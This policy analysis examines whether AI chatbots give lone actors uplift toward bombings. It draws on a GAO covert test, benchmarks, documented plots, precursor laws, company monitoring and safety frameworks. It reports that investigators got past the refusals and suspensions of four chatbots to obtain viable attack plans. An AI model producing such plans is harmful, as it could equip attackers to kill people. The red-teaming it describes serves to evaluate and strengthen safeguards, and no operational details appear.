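The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, covertly tested four chatbots in spring 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan and published the results in November. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators chose the four most-used platforms, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They consulted experts to select two scenarios, a mass-casualty attack with a home-made bomb and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two platforms to each. They did not disclose which platform produced which plan.

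All four platforms produced plans that GAO judged viable, each in less than 12 hours. Each platform also refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got past these safeguards every time.

Investigators tested each platform only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). All four attempts succeeded, which shows that the safeguards could fail but gives only a rough idea of how often. Even if the attempts had been a random sample, the true success rate could be as low as 40%, or 16% for the bomb scenario alone, which was tested twice. The test also can't rank the platforms, because no platform received both scenarios.

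GAO concluded that malicious people who carried out the plans could have caused grave harm to the country's security and economy. The conclusion assumes they would have obtained the materials, done the work competently and avoided arrest. The test covered only planning, so it did not measure how likely they were to succeed at these steps.

All four companies replied to GAO, saying that they continually test their systems, use several layers of protection and had improved their products since the spring. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that they generally pointed to existing policies and added that models make mistakes or that the technology cannot stop every harmful use. Anthropic wrote that it designs its safeguards on the assumption that someone can defeat any single one, and it disputed the comparison between the models.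 Only a repeat of the test could show whether the reported improvements would have changed the outcome.

One company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and said that a third had received benign answers, a third had been refused, and a third had been redirected towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, a director at GAO, said that this almost showed off the safeguards, but that the investigators still got the information they were after, according to FedScoop. Both accounts can be accurate, because a model may handle nearly every prompt well and still give a persistent user a complete plan. The share of prompts it handles well is therefore a poor measure of what that user obtains.

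The difference between GAO's result and the 80% refusal rate for explosives probably has a similar explanation. Tech Against Terrorism asked once and recorded the answer, while GAO's investigators kept trying until they had a plan. Asking once is better for comparing models, because every model gets the same questions. Repeated attempts are closer to what a determined person would do, but the outcome depends on the investigators' skill and patience.

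### Comparing answers with a web search

Many people object to such tests because the information was already public. To address this, Tech Against Terrorism had an AI agent run equivalent web searches for each prompt and collect what a competent person could have found in a comparable time. Graders then judged how much the model's answer added, so a model that merely repeated an easily found page would get no credit for uplift.

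The comparison improves on counting refusals, but its result depends on who the graders imagine is searching. A competent searcher finds more than a novice, so the method may understate how much an answer helps a beginner. It may also overstate the help to someone prepared to read for months, as many lone actors are. An agent may search better or worse than a person. The result also depends on the graders' standards. In the UK AI Security Institute's study of fraud, which also compared answers with a basic search, graders rated a far smaller share of answers useful than in Tech Against Terrorism's study, but the two studies covered different crimes and models, so the gap can't be attributed to grading alone.

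GAO concedes that the information in its plans was not new, but argues that the platforms assembled it within hours, when the work would otherwise have taken weeks or months. The tests had a 12-hour limit, but GAO's summary of its methods does not mention anyone making the same plans without AI, so "weeks or months" appears to be a judgement. Saving that time matters a great deal if the person would otherwise have lost interest, but little if they would have spent those months anyway.

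The objection is strong if it means only that the facts are public somewhere. The British police files support it, since most of the lone actors in them appear to have had bomb-making manuals already. Another set of written instructions would have added little for most of them.

But the objection often includes a second claim, that a novice could have found and understood the right facts without AI. The biology trials are evidence against this, because novices with AI did far better on written problems than novices who could search the same public sources without it. In the laboratory, the advantage was much smaller and may not have existed. A chatbot can therefore help even when the information is public, but probably less than a comparison of texts would suggest.

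Hadley replies to the objection by arguing that small amounts of help and encouragement build up over a long exchange. This is plausible, but his pilot could not test it because every exchange ended after one answer. He plans to include longer conversations in future versions. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes another benchmark, which is being developed with the Christchurch Call Foundation and uses simulated conversations to examine how chatbots respond when a user may be moving towards violence. That would help to measure a chatbot's effect on a user's will to act, which single questions about weapons largely miss.

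### From an answer to a capable person

An answer has to be correct to help anyone build something. Tech Against Terrorism assessed accuracy for the most dangerous weapons, and GAO consulted experts, including the commander of a large city's bomb squad. According to FedScoop, Walsh said the experts had confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate. Their confirmation is much better evidence than a grader's impression that an answer sounds professional. However, GAO and its experts first had to decide which parts of the plans they could safely validate, and expert review is not the same as trying the plan. Neither organisation can publish the answers, so outsiders have to trust the assessments.

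Experts may also misjudge whether instructions are sufficient for a beginner, because they fill in missing steps without noticing. A beginner's problems are also hard to see from the outside. In the Active Site trial, the organisers at first overlooked how many participants had chosen the wrong materials.

None of the three tests had a novice try to follow the answers, even on a safe substitute task, so they don't measure whether a beginner would notice an error, understand a correct instruction or have the skill to carry it out. A test that grades only the text would give two equally accurate models the same score, even though one might help a beginner much more because its explanations are easier to follow.

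The testers also differ from the people they imitate. GAO's investigators were professionals with a fixed goal, and a suspended account mattered little to them. A real attacker may be less skilled at getting answers but have months to try, and may tell the chatbot things about his life that change how it responds. Some people who ask about bombs are curious or briefly angry, and a refusal may make them drop the subject. Others will look elsewhere or use a knife instead. These tests can't show how many people would react in each way, because a tester who is refused records the refusal and moves on to the next question.

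## Known plots in which attackers used AI

Tech Against Terrorism has logged more than 30 cases in which plotters used AI as an operational assistant, and American officials have described AI use in two bombings in 2025. These cases show that some attack planners consult chatbots, which tests of the chatbots can't establish. They are much weaker evidence that AI made any attack possible or more deadly, and researchers who study them disagree about how much the use of AI matters.

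### Counting the cases

Until recently, very few such plots were known. In a report on Britain's terrorism laws in 2023, the government's independent reviewer, Jonathan Hall, discussed a man arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. The man had told a chatbot, which he regarded as his girlfriend, about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. Hall knew of no other case anywhere in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed attack planning. An article from GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, responded that this was out of date and listed a foiled plot in Singapore, an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers, the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs and a mass stabbing at a school.

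At least three of those five cases involved a crossbow or a knife, which take little instruction to use. If the chatbot contributed anything at Windsor, it probably affected the man's will to act. The use of AI in a plot therefore does not show that AI lowered the knowledge barrier.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, chose its cases more narrowly. In ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (October 2026), Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova considered only operational use in Europe and North America. They excluded the many militants and sympathisers who use AI to produce or spread propaganda. They identified at least eleven violent plots since the beginning of 2025 in which chatbots had played a part, and analysed twelve, one of which may be older. They compared these plots with experts' assessments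 of how terrorists might misuse AI. Excluding propaganda makes the count more relevant here, but operational use still includes choosing a target, for example, which has little to do with learning to build anything.

*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) reports that plotters in the authors' own database for that year used AI in three broad ways: to learn things, to picture the attack they had in mind, and to refine their tactics in conversation. The first bears most directly on the knowledge barrier. Picturing an attack doesn't teach anyone how to carry it out, though it might strengthen a person's resolve. Refining a plan in conversation most distinguishes using a chatbot from using a manual.

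Tech Against Terrorism's tracker is broader than ICCT's dataset because it includes mass violence as well as terrorism. According to Hadley, by July 2026 its cases involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. It covers only public cases, according to a summary by Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation. DW, the German broadcaster, reports attacks and foiled plots involving AI in the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria. Many plots probably appear in several of these lists, so adding the totals would count them more than once.

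The figure of 70 deaths may include some that AI did little to cause. If a gunman used a chatbot to plan his route, everyone he killed would be counted, even if he already knew the route. The total also includes group attacks, which may account for many of the deaths.

There is also no good way to turn the counts into a rate. Police in the EU arrested 486 people for terrorism-related offences in 2025, according to Europol, but that number is the wrong denominator because many such offences involve no plan to attack anyone. ICCT's eleven plots are also spread over almost two years and two continents. Plotters have probably used chatbots much more often than any of these lists record, because so many people now use them for everyday questions.

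### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025 a vehicle exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver died, and seven people nearby suffered minor injuries. Six days later the sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said the driver had used ChatGPT in his preparations. McMahill called this a "game-changer" and said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had provided information that was already public and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

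The two statements are compatible, because McMahill was describing the driver's use of the chatbot and OpenAI was describing what was available without it. Neither establishes whether the driver would have done the same thing without a chatbot. He was a serving soldier in the US Army's Special Forces, so he was far from a typical novice. His training may have left him with little need for advice, or it may have helped him ask better questions and judge the answers. An FBI official described the event as an apparent suicide, so it is debatable whether it belongs in a count of terrorist attacks.

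On 17 May 2025 a car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing the bomber and injuring four other people. The FBI called the bombing an intentional act of terrorism. Investigators later said that records from an AI chat program showed the bomber had used the program to research explosives.

Those investigators also described a human helper. In June federal prosecutors charged a second man with providing material support. They alleged that he had supplied the bomber with materials and had run experiments with him while staying at the bomber's home a few months before the attack. The second man died in custody that month, so no trial will test the allegations. If they are true, the bomber practised with another person as well as consulting a chatbot, and the records can't show which of them taught him more. Whether he was a lone actor would then depend on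 how much outside help the definition allows, as it does with McVeigh and Nichols.

Neither bomb killed anyone except the attacker. These outcomes don't show whether the AI's advice was good or bad. Casualties depend on many things besides the attacker's knowledge (the Palm Springs clinic, for instance, had no patients that day), and people without AI have also built bombs that exploded. To judge the advice, an investigator would have to establish what each man already knew, which answers he relied on and what else he had read, and even a complete chat log would cover only part of that.

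### Groups that use AI

In documented cases, organisations have used AI more systematically than these two men did. According to a GNET (2026) review, Islamic State and Boko Haram have promoted AI to their members for purposes that include attack planning and work on weapons, while individuals have used chatbots for violent fantasies and manifestos as well as for operational help.

The most detailed evidence about groups comes from Antonia Juelich at Cambridge University. Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), according to Ingram's *The Handler Was the App*. ADF Magazine reports that Juelich found specialised units and internal training in the use of AI. Former members said chatbots had helped them plan attacks and solve problems with weapons.

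One of Juelich's cases shows why such evidence is a poor guide to lone actors. ISWAP used AI to work out how its fighters could copy a motorcycle jump from a film to cross trenches. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. The chatbot provided written knowledge, and the group acquired the practical skill through repeated attempts. ISWAP also had mechanics to prepare the motorcycles. A lone actor has no mechanics to help him and no one to continue if he makes a fatal mistake.

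Juelich describes Boko Haram's use of AI as still conventional, although some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. The interviews are good evidence that the groups valued AI, because people rarely set up units and training for something they find useless. They are weaker evidence of how much AI improved the groups' results, because former fighters can't observe what their unit would have achieved without a chatbot, and they may credit AI with successes that came more from experience.

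The deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025 is also a group case. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. When one member of a cell consults a chatbot, the answer adds to knowledge the others may already have.

### Why use does not prove uplift

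Investigators of a real plot can't observe what the attacker would have done without AI. Suppose police find that a man asked a chatbot about part of his plan and then carried it out. He might have been unable to do it otherwise, he might have found the same facts elsewhere a week later, or he might have known them already and wanted reassurance. The chat log could look much the same in all three cases. A wrong answer could even have delayed him, and he would still be counted as an AI-assisted attacker.

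The same problem arose with the European plotters who had downloaded manuals, since having a manual did not show that anyone had learned from it. Chat logs are somewhat better evidence because they show what a person was trying to find out and roughly when. If a log showed someone stuck on a problem for weeks and then solving it within a day of getting an answer, that would be fairly strong evidence of uplift, though an investigator would still need to know what else the person did that week.

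Comparing known plots that involved AI with those that did not won't show whether AI helps plotters carry out attacks, because some plots are more likely to be discovered than others. Suppose 100 plotters use AI and 100 do not. Ten people in each group carry out an attack, so AI makes no difference. The public learns of all 20 attacks. Among the plotters who do not attack, police discover 30% of those who used AI, because their conversations left evidence, and 10% of those who did not.

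| | Used AI | Did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 100 | 100 |
| Carried out an attack | 10 | 10 |
| Discovered before attacking | 27 | 9 |
| Known cases | 37 | 19 |
| Share of known cases that became attacks | 27% | 53% |

Judging by the known cases, AI would seem to halve a plotter's chance of carrying out an attack. Bias can also have the opposite effect. If investigators searched every attacker's phone thoroughly but seldom looked for chatbot use after an early arrest, they would find AI use mainly in completed attacks, and AI would seem to make plotters more successful. Nobody knows which bias is larger, and the answer may differ between countries.

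Cases also surface late. Hadley calls arrests and prosecutions that mention an AI model a lagging indicator, because they reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only what reached a criminal charge. Hall's report came out in July 2025, after both the Las Vegas and the Palm Springs explosions, though he may have written the passage about Windsor well before then. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning an attack on a school. They allege that the teenager used AI in the planning, but most of the details are still secret. Researchers could wait for a verdict rather than rely on the allegation, but their evidence would then be about older models.

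Cases are counted after a delay, so a low count is less reassuring because it mostly reflects what people did with earlier models. A rising count is also hard to interpret. Broekaert and Webber describe a notable rise in 2025, but by then police and journalists had learned to look for chatbot use. After a sheriff announces the "first" case of this kind, other investigators are more likely to check for chatbot use and to mention it when they find it.

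### Efficiency or new capability

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, security researchers at Coventry University, argued in CTC Sentinel in May 2026 that analysts often overstate the risk. They accept that terrorists use generative AI and will use it more. But they think it makes terrorists more efficient at tasks they could already do, and they see little evidence that it significantly improves what terrorists can achieve.

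The argument relies on the concept of an affordance, which is what a tool enables a particular user to do. Unlike a feature, an affordance depends on the user as well as the tool. A piano has the same keys for everyone, but only some people can play a sonata on it. A false affordance is something a user wrongly believes a tool enables them to do. A chatbot could create one by giving a beginner confidently worded but mistaken instructions.

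Glazzard and his colleagues assess AI by its capability, availability and effect. Availability is high almost everywhere people have internet access. On capability, they agree that AI speeds up propaganda and research on targets, but point out that terrorists could do such research from a laptop long before chatbots existed. They found many imagined scenarios involving new methods of attack, but little evidence that anyone had used a chatbot to develop one. They say terrorists innovate mostly by finding new uses for cheap, readily available things.

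Broekaert and Clarke give the example of the man who drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. He had used smart glasses for reconnaissance, but the attack itself needed no new technology.

Glazzard and his colleagues also cite history as a reason for caution. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might use a computer as a weapon of mass disruption. They write that by May 2026 nobody could confidently attribute a single destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. During the same years, attackers killed people with knives and vehicles. This record is a good reason to ask for evidence before accepting a new warning. It is less useful for predicting the effect of chatbots, because learning to carry out a destructive cyberattack took rare skills, whereas almost anyone can ask a chatbot a question.

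Because Glazzard and his colleagues focus on new methods, their argument is also less reassuring about lone actors than about organisations. A person working alone gains a capability if he learns to do something that trained militants have done for decades, even though it is not new to terrorism as a whole. Glazzard and his colleagues address part of this when they write that chemical, biological and radiological weapons still require a great deal of skill. They say much less about whether AI could help an untrained person to use an established method.

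Some of their evidence also became outdated quickly. To support the view that terrorists had been slow to take up AI, they cited the political scientist Thomas Hegghammer's observation that jihadists did not seem to be using it. Juelich published the interviews with former Boko Haram and ISWAP members two months later. Slow adoption in general remains plausible, and another GNET article calls it piecemeal and its impact limited so far, but Hegghammer's observation is no longer a good reason for confidence.

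Hadley, writing in the same journal that July, agreed with nearly all of their reasoning but drew a different conclusion. If terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, then a model without working safeguards should appeal to them. His argument that small amounts of help add up also applies to their reasoning, because many efficiency gains could together make a large difference.

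For example, suppose a plot has ten independent stages and a plotter has an 80% chance of getting through each. His chance of completing the plot is about 11%. If AI raises his chance at each stage to 84%, a change that would be hard to detect in a study of a single stage, his chance of completing the plot rises to about 17%. Glazzard and his colleagues might reasonably call each of these changes an efficiency gain, but together they would raise the success rate by more than 60%.

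A higher risk of detection might also cancel out the gains. If using AI left traces that gave investigators an extra 5% chance of stopping him at each stage, his chance of completing the plot would fall back to about 10%, slightly lower than without AI. Glazzard and his colleagues mention this risk to the terrorist, since a record of what he asked can serve as a warning or as evidence. Small gains also multiply only if they help with different stages. Ten helpful answers about the same problem may add little after the first, and none helps if the person stops for a reason unrelated to information.

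Efficiency also matters more to a lone actor than to an organisation. Faster preparation mainly saves an organisation's members time, but it can make a lone actor more capable because he may finish something he would otherwise have abandoned. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) takes a position between the two sides. He expects AI to lower barriers, including those to planning, and to give counter-terrorism agencies better tools, but he does not expect it to transform terrorism overnight.

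The two sides agree on some points despite their different conclusions. In an interview with CTC Sentinel (2025), Hadley himself called most terrorist activity online "quite rudimentary", although he warned that governments were in a race to understand AI before hostile states and more sophisticated terrorists did. Both sides also complain that speculative catastrophes draw money and attention away from more ordinary threats. However, Glazzard and his colleagues consider much of the concern about AI-enabled terrorism speculative, while Hadley sees terrorists' use of AI as a harm that is already happening.

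More cases of use would not settle this, because Glazzard and his colleagues already accept that terrorists use AI. Better evidence would be a change in results, such as untrained lone actors succeeding more often with methods they used to fail at. There is no clear sign of such a change yet. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from security services in 23 EU countries and found that the threat had persisted but not fundamentally changed. But most of those reports came out in 2025, so they largely describe a period before the newest models. They also assess the threat as a whole, which could stay level even if a few lone actors had become more capable.

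There are too few attacks to show much about whether AI has made bombing easier for lone actors. Lone actors completed 12 attacks in the EU in 2025, and none was a bombing. In the older European data, roughly one launched attack in ten relied on explosives alone. If that share still held, a year with no bombings among 12 attacks would occur by chance about 28% of the time. If AI had doubled the share to one in five, such a year would still occur about 7% of the time.

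## The barriers that do not depend on knowledge

Someone who learns from a chatbot how to build a bomb still has to get the materials, and the people around him may notice and report him. Governments control the sale of certain chemicals, prosecute people who collect or spread instructions, and ask the public to report suspicions. AI companies look for dangerous conversations. Most of the evidence that these measures work is indirect, because agencies and companies can count reports and bans but seldom know how many attacks they prevented.

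### Controls on materials

Explosives precursors are chemicals that have legitimate uses but can also be used to make explosives. Under EU Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, members of the public may not buy, import, possess or use restricted precursors without a licence. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) shows that many member states issue none. In those that do, officials consider whether the applicant needs the product, whether something less dangerous would do, and whether the applicant has a criminal record anywhere in the EU.

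Businesses can still buy these products. According to the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019), a summary of the law, sellers must ask business customers for proof of identity, their trade and the intended use, and keep the answers for 18 months. Sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions, including attempted ones, within 24 hours to a national contact point open day and night. A buyer can therefore come to the attention of the police even if he buys nothing. National authorities enforce the rules and set the penalties, and each country must run awareness campaigns for the relevant trades at least once a year.

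Britain has a similar system under the Poisons Act 1972. Members of the public need a Home Office licence for regulated precursors, and sellers must report suspicious transactions. American federal law licenses the manufacture, sale and purchase of explosives themselves. For chemicals with everyday uses, the US government relies more on voluntary reports, which the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security encourage through visits and training for shops.

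Most of the evidence on the results of restricting precursors comes from the EU's earlier regulation. The Commission said in an early report, reproduced by EU Monitor, that it was too soon to draw conclusions from the data on licences, reports and enforcement. According to the European Parliament, a later review found that the amount of precursors on the market had fallen and that member states were receiving more reports of suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts. The fall in supply suggests that the restrictions changed what people could buy. The rise in reports is harder to interpret, because sellers may have become more alert or more people may have been trying to buy precursors.

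Neither figure measures bombings. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018), the European Commission's case for the present regulation, repeats both findings but adds that people were still using precursors to make explosives illegally. Total attack numbers are also of little use, because they include every kind of attack. The Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026), a counter-terrorism plan, reports that terrorist incidents in the EU rose from 57 in 2019 to 120 in 2023, then fell to 58 in 2024. The present regulation was in force for much of the rise and all of the fall. The Commission is now reviewing it, partly because extremists remain interested in home-made explosives.

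Individual cases show more directly that reports from sellers can stop a plot. In 2011 a chemical supplier and a freight company in the United States each reported a suspicious order by a student in Texas. The FBI investigated and arrested him, and a jury later convicted him of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction. Nobody can calculate a success rate from such cases, because sellers don't report purchases that they don't find suspicious.

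Even an effective control may not offset a rise in attempts. Suppose ten people a year try to buy precursors for an attack, and sellers' reports lead to the arrest of half of them, leaving five. If AI encouraged twice as many people to try, ten would remain even though the control worked as well as before. Without the control, there would be twenty. These barriers are also not entirely separate from knowledge, because a chatbot might advise someone on how to get past them. Safeguards therefore have to cover more than technical questions about explosives.

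### Laws on instructional material

A 1999 US federal law makes it a crime to teach someone how to make or use an explosive, or to distribute information on the subject, with the intent that it be used for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to do so knowing that the particular recipient intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

Congress limited the offence in this way because of the First Amendment. The Supreme Court held in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) that the government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker means to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Instructions are different from advocacy, but a ban on facts about explosives would also affect the chemistry textbooks, novels and histories of warfare that contain them. The Justice Department advised Congress in 1997 that a law could probably survive a challenge if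 it depended on the speaker's intent or knowledge. As a result, a person who posts instructions for anyone to read, and says nothing about their use, is difficult to prosecute.

Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism and, since 2019, to view it online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant planned an attack. The courts have narrowed the offence by requiring that the material give practical help and be of a kind that calls for an explanation, so a train timetable doesn't count. A defendant with a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research, is not guilty.

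The free-speech objection is stronger against section 58 than against the American law, because a person can commit the section 58 offence without intending any harm. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected in 2018 that extending the offence to online viewing threatened the right to receive information. The reasonable-excuse defence helps people with a professional reason for their curiosity, but it may be harder to use for a teenager who downloads a manual out of bravado. Supporters answer that if police had to wait for proof of a plan, they might act too late.

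Section 58 gives police grounds to arrest people early. It has been less successful at preventing people from getting instructions, since most lone actors in British police files appear to have had bomb-making manuals. But those files can't show how many other people the law deterred. A saved chatbot answer could fall within the wording of section 58, but the American offence is a poor fit for an AI company, which will rarely intend or know of a particular user's crime.

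Other laws require online platforms to take material down. In the EU, a platform must remove terrorist content, which includes instructions for making explosives, within an hour of an official order. That rule was written for public posts. A chatbot gives its answer to one user without publishing it, so there may be no post to remove.

### Reports from people nearby

Family, friends and colleagues often have the first chance to notice a plot, since many lone actors reveal their views or intentions beforehand. This can prevent an attack only if someone takes what they hear seriously, is willing to report it and knows whom to tell. Relatives may fear that they are mistaken, or that the police will ruin the life of someone who only needed help. Programmes that offer support before any crime has occurred, such as Prevent in Britain, try to make the decision to report easier.

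The usefulness of a report also depends on the response to it. The teenager who murdered three girls in Southport in 2024 had been referred to Prevent three times, and an official review concluded that the programme had closed his case too early. Cases like this get far more attention than referrals that are not followed by violence. When no violence follows, it is usually impossible to tell whether the programme prevented it or the person would never have committed any.

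Chatbots could weaken this barrier because a lone actor can take his questions and grievances to one instead of to an acquaintance, who then never becomes suspicious. The warning sign may still exist in the chatbot company's records, so it matters what the company does with them.

### Company rules, monitoring and bans

AI companies forbid the use of their products to build explosives. OpenAI's rules prohibit terrorism, violence and weapons development, and Anthropic's policy has mentioned high-yield explosives since 2025. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, the company may remove access from anyone who breaks the rules or circumvents the safeguards. Such a rule does little to deter someone planning a murder, but it gives the company grounds to act before he commits a crime.

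OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company enforces its rules. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff then review them in context, including the user's earlier behaviour. Staff can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user may appeal. OpenAI tells the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. It does not require the user to have stated a target, method and time, because people planning violence may never state all three in a chat.

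The company has since tightened several rules for teenagers. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that in July 2026 it began to notify parents with linked accounts when a teenager breaks its rules on violence. In October it announced that users it believes to be under 18 would get less practical information about weapons, even if they showed no violent intent. The October change addresses the knowledge barrier directly, but it also means refusing some harmless questions, and it depends on how well the company can guess a user's age.

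OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it did not reveal how many led to arrests, how many involved threats to particular people, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without those figures, the referrals could cover a large or tiny share of dangerous users. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing any of these figures.

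There is even less information about Anthropic. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two referrals to police within six weeks, one over an alleged threat to the company's chief executive. Brinsa found no published threshold for either referral.

In the best-known failure, OpenAI banned a user in June 2025 over activity related to gun violence but did not tell the police. In February 2026 that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting law enforcement. OpenAI says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its higher threshold for a referral. The plaintiffs in dozens of lawsuits allege that the safety team had recommended calling the police. The ban alone did not prevent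 the attack, and nobody has established whether a call to the police would have.

### The cost to privacy

Plotters are so rare that even an accurate detection system will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. If its system flags 90% of the plotters and only 0.1% of everyone else, it flags 90 plotters and about 100,000 innocent users, or roughly 1,100 innocent users for each plotter. If human reviewers then correctly dismiss 99% of the innocent users and mistakenly dismiss 10% of the plotters, 81 plotters and about 1,000 innocent users remain. But the reviewers would have to read the private conversations of about 100,000 innocent people, some of them novelists or people confiding thoughts they would never act on.

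A referral can have serious consequences before any court has heard the evidence. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested after OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI. The authorities accused him of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days and released him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies the accusation and objects that investigators received only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI cites the case as evidence that referrals work. The referral may have saved a child's life, but outsiders can't tell from the published facts.

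*오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026), a Korean lawyer's column on the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, explains that an AI company may face a negligence claim if it stays silent about a user and a privacy claim if it reports them. A company that looks for danger may also carry more responsibility than one that never looks. The column recommends that companies decide in advance who makes the decision and by what criteria, and keep a record that nobody can alter. These steps would also help outsiders judge whether the threshold for reporting was reasonable.

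Police can also ask for data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, along with 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. For the previous six months, OpenAI reported 75, 224 and 10, and said it disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests and one of the 10 emergency requests. The totals show that chatbot records are becoming a more common source of evidence, but they cover all kinds of investigation and don't show how often the records help to prevent an attack.

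### Why safety frameworks may overlook explosives

The largest developers also have safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for before releasing a model and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks focus on catastrophes. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, covered harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A lone actor's bomb would almost never cause nearly that much harm, so a model could make such attacks noticeably easier without crossing any threshold.

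Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, found that the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't treat terrorism as a separate risk. OpenAI's framework does mention terrorists as people who might seek weapons of mass destruction. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't list terrorism separately either. A test labelled "CBRNE" may also leave out explosives, as Meta's did.

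There is a good argument for these priorities. Suppose small bombings kill 20 people a year, and each year there is a one in 1,000 chance of an engineered outbreak that kills 100,000. Outbreaks would then average 100 deaths a year, five times as many as bombings, which justifies spending more of the testing budget on them. But these invented figures would not justify ignoring bombings, and an average of 20 deaths a year is easier to check against experience than a one in 1,000 chance.

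Less measurement also does not necessarily mean weaker protection. In Tech Against Terrorism's tests, models refused requests about explosives more often than requests about some other weapons. But developers lack evidence about uplift, so they can't tell whether a new model has made the remaining failures to refuse more dangerous. Heath, who has worked as a paid tester for OpenAI and Anthropic, recommends regular tests devoted to terrorism and a shared system for reporting how terrorists misuse models. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, has started work on common practices, with a working group on AI safety products and their exploitation by terrorists (GIFCT, 2025). Participation is voluntary, and agreed practices do not in themselves measure risk.

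### Models without a provider

Monitoring, bans and referrals all require a company that can see the conversation. No company can see it when someone runs an open-weight model on his own computer, and other people may have removed the safeguards from the version he uses. If he uses the model through a website, the site's operator could monitor him but may have no staff to do so.

Strict monitoring of the big commercial services could therefore push the most careful plotters elsewhere. It would still catch people who are impulsive, don't expect monitoring, or prefer the product they already use. Nobody has measured how large each group is. Developers of open-weight models can protect against misuse mainly before release, by limiting what the model learns or deciding not to publish it. Precursor controls and reports from relatives apply whichever model a person uses, and even if he uses none.

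Privacy is an argument against monitoring local models. Many people choose these models because no company can read their conversations, and nearly all of them have lawful reasons. A law that required monitoring of software on private computers would intrude on privacy much more than the current rules for online services do.

### The American assessment bill

U.S. Congress' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026) is the American proposal that deals most directly with terrorists' use of AI. The Senate bill, which Rick Scott and Cynthia Lummis introduced in June, would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess the threat every year. The Office of Senator Rick Scott's *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Track Terrorist Organizations* (2026) says the department would have to publish each assessment and brief congressional committees within 30 days.

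The House passed its own version in November 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, according to LegiScan's *US HB1736* (2025). Both bills were still in committee in September 2026. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again. August Pfluger, who introduced the House bill, has also asked the Government Accountability Office to review how AI has changed terrorists' abilities and how agencies work with technology companies, according to Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026).

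Heath points out that the act would not require AI developers to test their models or reduce the risk. It could still give researchers a regular official count of cases, which they now lack, that includes evidence from closed investigations. How much it would reveal about lone actors depends on its scope. Scott's office describes the subject as designated terrorist organisations, and the House version also refers to organisations, but many of the people who might gain most from a chatbot don't belong to one.
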